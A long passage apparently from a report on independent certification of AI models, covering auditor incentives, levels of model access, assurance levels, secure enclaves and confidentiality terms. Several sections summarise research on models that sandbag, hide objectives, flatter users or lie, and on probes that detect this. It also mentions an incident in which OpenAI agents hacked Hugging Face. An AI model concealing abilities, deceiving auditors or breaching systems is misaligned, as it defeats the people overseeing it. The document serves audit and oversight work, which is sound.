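Donors also have opinions and interests. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees, who according to Brundage "know where the bodies are buried". That knowledge may lead them to support strict audits, but employees often own shares in their companies, which could bias them towards lenient ones. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may have the opposite bias, which is part of the dispute over effective altruism. Having several donors with different views would be safer than having one, and publishing the list would let readers judge for themselves.

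Donors are also unlikely to pay for routine certification. A donor may well fund research on whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but has less reason to pay for re-testing every scan-reading model after every update, especially when the vendors could afford it.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly between a certifier and a company it assesses. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions. Because a long ban would shrink an already small pool of experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it.

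Share ownership raises a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but people who have left a private AI company may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

Brundage and colleagues also want certifiers to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A certifier that worked only for five equally large AI developers would get 20% of its fees from each. It could stay below the threshold by also certifying hospital and banking models.

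### An overseer of auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit companies listed on the US stock market, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI that would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw credentials from those who do it badly. To make capture harder, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and its funding would come from several sources.

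Such a body would make a false pass more likely to be exposed and more damaging to the auditor if it was, but the auditor might still gain from giving one. Sarbanes–Oxley left companies to hire their own auditors, and Congress rejected compulsory rotation even though three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour. An overseer of AI auditors might also struggle to recognise bad audits until the profession agrees on what a good one looks like. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. This resembles the Gujarat re-tests but would cost far more per audit.

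An overseer could also set a minimum scope for certification, because even an independent certifier is of little use if it assesses too narrow a question. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

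An overseer with real powers, a compulsory levy and compulsory insurance would all require legislation. The six companies that have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 could act sooner. For example, each could sign a three-year, fixed-fee contract that it can't cancel because of a bad report. The auditor would then have much less to gain from leniency until the contract came up for renewal.

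## How much access to a model a certifier needs

Even a certifier with no financial reason to be lenient can miss a serious fault if the vendor lets it see too little. In the early 2020s, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, which lets auditors only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than this because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

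The two positions are compatible. Later experiments have made the question more specific. How much access a certifier needs depends on the claim it has to check, and for some claims more testing can replace deeper access.

### From outputs to staff interviews

**Outputs.** Black-box access is enough to count the strokes a scan-reading model finds and the false alarms it raises. The vendor of a general-purpose model can make this access more useful without exposing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways, such as switching off the safety filters, showing the model's written reasoning or supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version won't answer a question about weapons, the helpful-only version can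 show whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it.

**Output probabilities.** A language model gives every possible next word a probability, but users normally see only the word it picks. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a tester who can see the probabilities can find it on the first try. In the stroke model, the equivalent is the score behind each yes or no. A certifier that sees the scores can tell whether the missed strokes fell just below the cutoff or far below it.

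A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and the numbers it computes between input and output are its hidden-layer values. A certifier with access to these values can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns that tend to accompany, for example, false answers. The probe provides statistical evidence and can be wrong.

**Weights.** A certifier with the weights can compute these values and also retrain the model. Retraining shows what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, which matters most when customers can download or retrain it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), output tests failed to expose models that hid their abilities. Probes did better but raised false alarms, and retraining restored full performance. Even so, the auditors classified only two of five models correctly.

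**Training data and records.** A certifier that can search the training data can check whether the vendor trained on the test questions. Records include incident logs, error rates of safety filters and the vendor's own test results, and vendors can share them in more or less detail. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues classify that as minimal disclosure, and full test reports and transcripts as comprehensive disclosure. METR had to trust OpenAI's statement, but an evaluator with the full reports could look for mistakes in them.

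Certifiers also need to interview staff, because a written procedure doesn't prove that anyone follows it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire on their models' abilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. The answers contained information that was missing from public documents. GovAI says the heads of frontier AI companies have now committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

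These kinds of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but researchers draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A certifier should therefore list what its access allowed it to do.

Deeper access does not always include the shallower kinds. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, although this black-box access is supposed to be the minimum.

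Certifiers also need enough time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, but treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If the evaluation takes longer, however, the vendor may change the model before releasing it.

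### Looking for hidden behaviour

The clearest case for deep access comes from a 2025 auditing game described by Goyal and colleagues. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send it questions failed. But the game tested a single model, and because the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which helped them succeed.

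A larger experiment gave less favourable results for access to internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to admit to these when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of the agent's attempts.

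The best tool raised that to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered hidden-layer values helped with some models but not others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had implanted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the milder of two methods to train the models not to confess. When the researchers had used example conversations instead, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%.

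Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool or couldn't separate its signal from noise. This is good evidence that access to internals does not help much if the investigator can't use it well. It is weaker evidence that internals are unnecessary, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The agent also had no training data to search, unlike the successful auditors in the 2025 game. The best tool lost most of its advantage on the models that were hardest to audit.

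People who write audit reports can also misuse evidence from inside the model, particularly if they use AI to draft the reports. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests for one such error, in which a report relies on internal evidence from a different case.

### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Neither experiment shows whether a certifier with little access could catch up by asking more questions. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, addressed this in November 2026. They varied three resources:

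- access, from outputs alone to the hidden layer nearest the input
- data, measured by the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, measured by the size of the auditor's probe.

For each combination, they trained a probe to do the audit and tested it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this 64 times per combination with different random choices, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If 1,000 queries without access to hidden layers worked as well as 100 queries with it, a certifier could offer the vendor a choice between the two. Another kind of probe might do better with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve.

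The study uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure performance on two of its three tasks. AUROC shows how well a test separates two classes, such as lies and honest replies. In that example, it is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A test that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

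**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, and asked the probe to estimate how differently each one treated two groups:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

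The gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly. In the lending example, counting approvals among 50 applicants from each group gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the error falls to about one point.

A vendor that knows it is under audit can cheat by reporting its model's answer for a different input. For example, a lender whose model rejects an applicant could report the answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing each substitute input to be as close as possible to the real one while getting the opposite answer with similar confidence.

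When the auditor saw only outputs, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it made and however large its probe was, because a yes for one applicant looks the same as a yes for another. The raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. The first layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps details about the applicant that later layers lose. More queries also helped once the auditor had some internal values, up to about 100 per classifier.

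Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, too low to accuse a vendor of cheating over a single answer. A more determined vendor could also try to fake the hidden-layer values, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking a yes-or-no answer.

For the third task, detecting lies, the researchers used four language models with publicly available weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

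| What the probe received | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These figures are averages over the four models with the largest probe. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly higher accuracy than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.92 against 0.90). Further layers added little. A certifier could therefore ask for only the layer closest to the output, which a vendor might accept more readily.

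Mistral was an exception. It gained more from deeper layers, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The high scores also need careful interpretation, because a test can score well and still flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch about 93% of lies while wrongly flagging about 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag about 93 of them along with about 700 honest replies. These flags are useful for deciding what to examine next, but they don't prove that any particular reply is a lie.

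The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With all the transcripts and all the layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On Llama and Mistral, the probes did no better than chance in a test where models facing a harmful request chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. More training transcripts often made these results worse, probably because the probe learned details of one kind of lie. This is a serious problem for a certifier, because a vendor's model may lie in ways that nobody has collected examples of.

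Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input values and artificial data. The third used real language models, but they were far from the frontier in late 2026, and the lies came from a benchmark. The study did not test access to weights or training data. It supports the general point that different claims need different resources more strongly than it supports any particular number of queries or layers.

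### The four AI Assurance Levels

When a certificate covers a whole company, it also matters how far the certifier has to trust what the company tells it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits largely by how little the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; outputs and output probabilities from several versions, plus selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; any deliberate concealment |
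| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, staff not following policy | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
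| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records of all computing, plus surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. For example, it repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers get the same model it examined. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

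The top two levels drop that assumption, which makes them much harder to reach. To rule out a secret model, an auditor must account for the company's computing power, since any large training run needs chips. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging to do well. AAL-3 would need logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from, and automatic monitoring of deployments. For AAL-4, auditors would also check the hardware, including by destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and several independent teams would repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

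In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Cost is another obstacle. Rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for either of the top two levels. A leading developer could easily afford any of these, but a small vendor of one scan-reading model might not be able to. The vendor wouldn't need such an audit to answer most of hospitals' questions.

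### Which claims need more than outputs

A certifier needs only a model's outputs to check claims about how the model performs on a defined set of cases. It usually needs more access to check claims about why the model behaves as it does, what else it could do or how the vendor built it.

| Claim | What the certifier needs |
|---|---|
| The model finds at least 95% of strokes in the test scans | Outputs |
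| Approval rates for two groups differ by no more than five percentage points | Outputs from thousands of cases |
| The vendor reported the model's real answer to each input | Hidden-layer values, or control over the computer that runs the model |
| The vendor did not train on the test questions | Training data |
| The model could not give useful help with an attack even without its safeguards | A version without safeguards, and permission to retrain it |
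| The model has no hidden objective | Weights and training data, though even these give no guarantee |
| The company followed its own release procedure | Decision records and staff interviews |
| The company has no undisclosed frontier models | Full records of computing use, as in AAL-3 |

A certifier can sometimes avoid having to verify the harder claims. If it writes new test questions and keeps them secret, it doesn't need to search the training data for them. If it runs the model on a computer it controls, the vendor can't substitute other answers for the model's. Vendors often refuse this kind of access to protect trade secrets, so getting it depends on technical and contractual safeguards, or on a legal duty such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

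A certifier can do its main job with black-box access for most specialised models, if it has enough test cases and knows which model is producing the answers. The strongest objection is that test scans never cover every hospital, and access to internals might reveal that the model relies on a misleading cue, such as the make of scanner. That is a good reason to ask for more access after a suspicious result, but a weaker reason to demand every model's weights, because a certifier can also look for the problem by testing the model on scans from many machines.

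A certifier that sees only a frontier model's outputs (black-box access) can make only a modest claim, such as that certain tests found no dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much a model has changed. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in abilities would call for some access to internals, and a step change would call for full access.

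If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when they can't get the evidence they need. Casper and colleagues add that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditor had and which methods it used. A certificate for the stroke model could say in one line that the auditor tested one named version on 2,000 stroke scans and saw only its outputs.

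## How model secrets and test secrets are protected

The more access a vendor gives a certifier, the more of its trade secrets it exposes. The certifier takes a risk too, because a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can read the test questions and train the next version on them.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when neither overlap is empty:

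P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, the certifier of the stroke-detection model may want its own copy of the model so that the vendor can't watch the test, while the vendor wants to keep the weights to itself. If the model fails, the vendor will want to see the scans it got wrong, but the certifier needs to keep those scans secret so it can use them in the next test.

### What each side could lose

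A model's weights are usually the vendor's most valuable secret. Bucknall and colleagues also count the model's architecture and training methods, which would help competitors, and the details of its safeguards, which would help people get around them. Vendors also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Hiding the training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and hiding the exact version makes it easier to give the evaluator one model and customers another. A certifier therefore has good reason to help protect the weights, but not to accept a model whose version isn't identified. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label, which identifies it without revealing how it works.

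Even black-box access carries some risk for the vendor. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use it to work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a rival model on its answers. Vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to limit queries, but a certifier may need thousands of them for a precise result.

The certifier's main secret is its test questions, some of which are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Replacing a test set can be expensive. Suppose a certifier uses 2,000 brain scans, and two specialists each spend ten minutes labelling every scan. A new set would take about 670 hours of specialists' time. If the vendor updated its model four times a year and the certifier needed new scans each time, the labelling would take almost 2,700 hours a year for one product.

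### Contract terms that protect secrets

Vendors and evaluators have long relied on contracts to protect their secrets. In a nondisclosure agreement, the certifier promises not to reveal what it learns about the model. The certifier also needs the vendor to promise not to keep, share or train on its test questions.

To reduce the risk of leaks, a contract can restrict access to secrets to named staff. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes its own precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it questions or read its answers. They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

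METR also trains new employees with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Some leaks are easy to overlook. For example, an employee who confirms that METR lacks access to one model gives a clue about which models it can access, and a bet on a public prediction market could reveal inside knowledge.

A vendor can protect documents by having auditors read them in a room on its premises and forbidding copying. This makes theft harder, but it also makes the auditor's work slower and harder to check. If the auditor can't take notes, for instance, a colleague can't later confirm that a document supports the auditor's conclusion.

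To protect the test questions, a vendor can promise to answer them without storing them. Trask and colleagues warn that such arrangements can fail by accident as well as through dishonesty. Safety monitoring could cause such an accident. If a certifier asks how to make a nerve agent, the vendor's misuse filters may flag the question and save a copy for staff to review. The promise should therefore cover those filters too.

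### Contract terms that shape the findings

Some confidentiality terms also give the vendor influence over what the public learns, and a few protect no secret at all.

| Term | What it protects | How a vendor could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Secrets of whichever side it covers | Treat the findings themselves as confidential |
| Named staff only | Unreleased models and documents | Reject an evaluator known to be critical |
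| On-site reading room | Documents | Allow too little time or too few notes |
| No logging of questions | Test questions | None, if the vendor keeps the promise |
| Check of the draft for secrets | Trade secrets and security details | Call an embarrassing fact a secret |
| Approval of the whole report | Little that a check for secrets would miss | Block an unfavourable report |
| Questions agreed in advance | Unrelated business information | Leave out the awkward questions |
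| Right to withdraw silently | The company's reputation | Leave after seeing bad results |

A certifier can let the vendor check results for secrets before publication if the certifier makes the final decision or can appeal to someone neutral. It should not give the vendor a right to approve publication, because a certificate would then mean only that the vendor was willing to publish the result.

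In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports to companies for review and approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This time, the companies received a draft a week before publication but could not veto the report. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

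The companies could also withdraw silently until they approved the release of any non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before they gave that approval. If two of six companies withdrew after reading unfavourable reports, the public would see only the four better results, much as it sees only the best scores when a vendor tests many versions. Announcing the participants at the start would prevent this, though fewer companies might then volunteer.

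METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is worse for the public because buyers need them to choose between vendors.

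### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how such terms can work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes them in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

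Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched ones that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem, so the report does not assess whether OpenAI responded well.

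The researchers could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. An evaluator that relies on the company for tools as well as evidence is less independent than one that can pay for its own tools.

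OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the investigation's general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, whether or not it was a trade secret. It also limited direct quotations from the models' written reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases as such. After feedback from OpenAI, METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

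These terms gave OpenAI a good deal of influence, but OpenAI also did more than it had first agreed to. The original plan was for two days on site. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much larger set of records. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR stood by its findings but admitted that some of its drafting and editing decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

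### The FRONTIER Act's access and redaction clauses

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would give verifiers a legal right to access that METR had to negotiate. A very large developer would have to provide timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This would probably let it ban taking the weights off the premises, but not edit the verifier's conclusions.

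The annual compliance auditors, whom every large developer would have to hire, would get weaker protection. They could also see unredacted documents, but the developer could make them read these on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. The bill does not require these restrictions to be narrowly tailored, and it allows them for more reasons, including cybersecurity, national security and public safety.

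A licensed verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. If a developer refused to let it query a model, for example, the government would learn of this from the report. The public copy could leave out information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms
- public safety
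- national security
- personal privacy.

The public copy would also have to describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal. This is much stricter than OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is the weak point, because the verifier mainly assesses those mechanisms. A developer could argue, sometimes correctly, that explaining why a filter failed would help attackers, and so remove the most important finding.

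The bill would therefore let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the bill's conditions, and could read the unredacted original in private. Hospitals, journalists and the verifier could not start this process, though the verifier could refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

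Officials could get the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, but the public could not obtain the Under Secretary's copies through the Freedom of Information Act. The developer and the verifier would both have to keep unredacted copies for at least five years, so investigators could check after an accident whether anyone had hidden a warning.

These clauses protect the developer's secrets far more than the verifier's. None of them forbids a developer from storing the verifier's test questions or training on them, and the verifier would have to describe its methods in a report that the developer receives. Regulations could add the missing protections. Until they do, a verifier would have to negotiate its own or use technology that keeps the questions hidden.

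### How a secure enclave works

Contracts allow leaks to be punished only if someone discovers them. A secure enclave is meant to prevent leaks by running the model and the test questions together where neither side can look. It relies on a chip with secret numbers that its manufacturer built in. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company that owns the computer can't read it.

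Trask and colleagues describe a test that uses an enclave to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the vendor. For the stroke model, it would go like this:

1. The vendor or the certifier rents a suitable computer from a cloud company and starts the enclave. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. As the software loads, the computer takes a hash of each layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This step is called measurement.
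3. The chip signs the hashes, which produces an attestation. The vendor and the certifier each check the signature. Each also supplies a random number that the chip must include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
4. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same program, anyone can build it and check the hashes independently.
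5. Over encrypted connections, the vendor uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the certifier uploads its scans and scoring code. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key to its memory. Anything left behind is unreadable.

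The fifth step is difficult if the code is secret. A vendor may not want the certifier to read the code that runs its model, but the certifier has to know that this code won't send the scans out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The certifier could then be confident that the hidden code can't leak the scans, without learning exactly what the code does.

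An enclave still requires some trust. Its guarantees fail if the chip's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together against a user. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software. But every customer gets the same version of those layers, so a cloud company can't quietly change them to spy on one certifier.

### The double-blind pilot of November 2026

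Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on a single graphics processor in Google's cloud. They believe it was the first time an enclave had allowed one organisation to test another's closed, frontier-class model without revealing the model to the tester or the private test questions to the model's owner.

The questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The evaluators chose them from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, which normally studies audits rather than performing them, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The paper gives no scores for either test, so it provides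 evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Google's model ran partly on proprietary code, and replacing that code with public software would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. An attestation can show that a particular program ran, but it can't show that the program handled the questions properly if nobody outside Google has read the code.

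AVERI also had to rely on Google to sign and verify the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they could not rebuild the exact version in use, because building it requires private signing keys. In this pilot Google was the vendor, the cloud company and the verifier of the attestation, whereas the usual assumption is that the cloud company has little reason to side with the vendor. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would make the result more convincing, though Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

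Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% and say that most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination. Certifiers could reduce that work by using the same contract and approved software for every client. The team has not yet extended the method to the large clusters of processors that the largest models need.

The pilot was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic provided a model, the nonprofit OpenMined set up the enclave and the UK AI Safety Institute ran the test. The model was GPT-2, which anyone could already download, and the questions were five items from a public biology dataset. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code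 but not its questions. Because a leak would have harmed neither side, the trial showed that the procedure worked but not that a company would trust it with a valuable model.

From that trial and some work with social media companies, Beers and Toner concluded that AI companies could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion was premature, because the only trial with an AI company had used public material. After the Gemini pilot, the claim is much stronger for modest-sized models that answer a fixed set of questions, such as many of those that hospitals buy. It remains weak for an audit of a whole company, because auditors can't use an enclave to interview staff or to see documents that the company never uploads.

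An enclave could also help check whether a vendor trained on the test questions. This requires comparing the questions with the training data, which would otherwise expose both sides' secrets. Inside an enclave, an approved program could make the comparison and release only the number of matches. The certifier would still have to make sure that the vendor had uploaded all of its training data.

In OpenMined's projects up to 2025, the model's owner could refuse any question a researcher proposed. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that require companies to take part in important research. Enclaves remove one reason to refuse, but a vendor that expects a bad result still has reason to do so.

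### What secrecy costs and what a certifier can publish

Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI found flaws in the coding tests it audited because its engineers could read the tasks. If a certifier's secret test scans are labelled with the wrong diagnosis, outsiders won't notice, and a good model may fail. The vendor can't easily challenge the result without seeing the scans. A second group of specialists, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could review the disputed cases and report how many were wrong.

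Confidentiality rules can also prevent an evaluator from warning people. METR tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information alone. This is sensible in conversation, because a hint from an evaluator could reveal a great deal. But a certifier's contract should explicitly allow it to report a serious danger to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

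A certifier can publish a lot without revealing the weights or the questions:

- the label of the exact version it tested
- the number and type of questions, and who wrote them
- the pass mark, the score and the margin of error
- what access it had, for how long, and what the vendor refused
- who paid, who could redact the report, and whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

Detailed scores reveal a little about the test. A vendor that could submit dozens of slightly different versions of a model and see a precise score for each might gradually learn which changes raise the score. The certifier can prevent most of this by limiting attempts and rounding the scores it returns.

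A certifier can also release some old questions. If the certifier of the stroke model retired 200 of its 2,000 scans each year, and the patients' privacy could be protected, outside doctors could check the retired scans for errors. Labelling replacements would take about 67 hours of specialists' time. Before each test, the certifier could publish a hash of the complete set of scans and answers. The hash would not reveal any of them, but a court or second auditor that later examined the set could use it to confirm that the certifier had not changed an answer after seeing the results.

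## Which tests fall to the certifier, the vendor and the deploying institution

A certifier may have deep access to a model and well-protected test questions, and still know nothing about the patients of one particular hospital. No single party can run every test well, so each test should go to the party that:

- has the information the test needs
- controls the thing under test, and so can run the test and act on the result
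- is credible when it reports the result.

Often one party meets all three conditions. A hospital that wants to know whether its night staff answer the model's alarms within ten minutes has the records, sets the rota and gains little from fooling itself.

Credibility matters most when someone other than the tester has to rely on the result. A hospital can use its own test results to decide whether to switch a model on. A regulator has less reason to trust those results, because a hospital that has already paid for the model may not want to admit a mistake.

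### Where the conditions conflict

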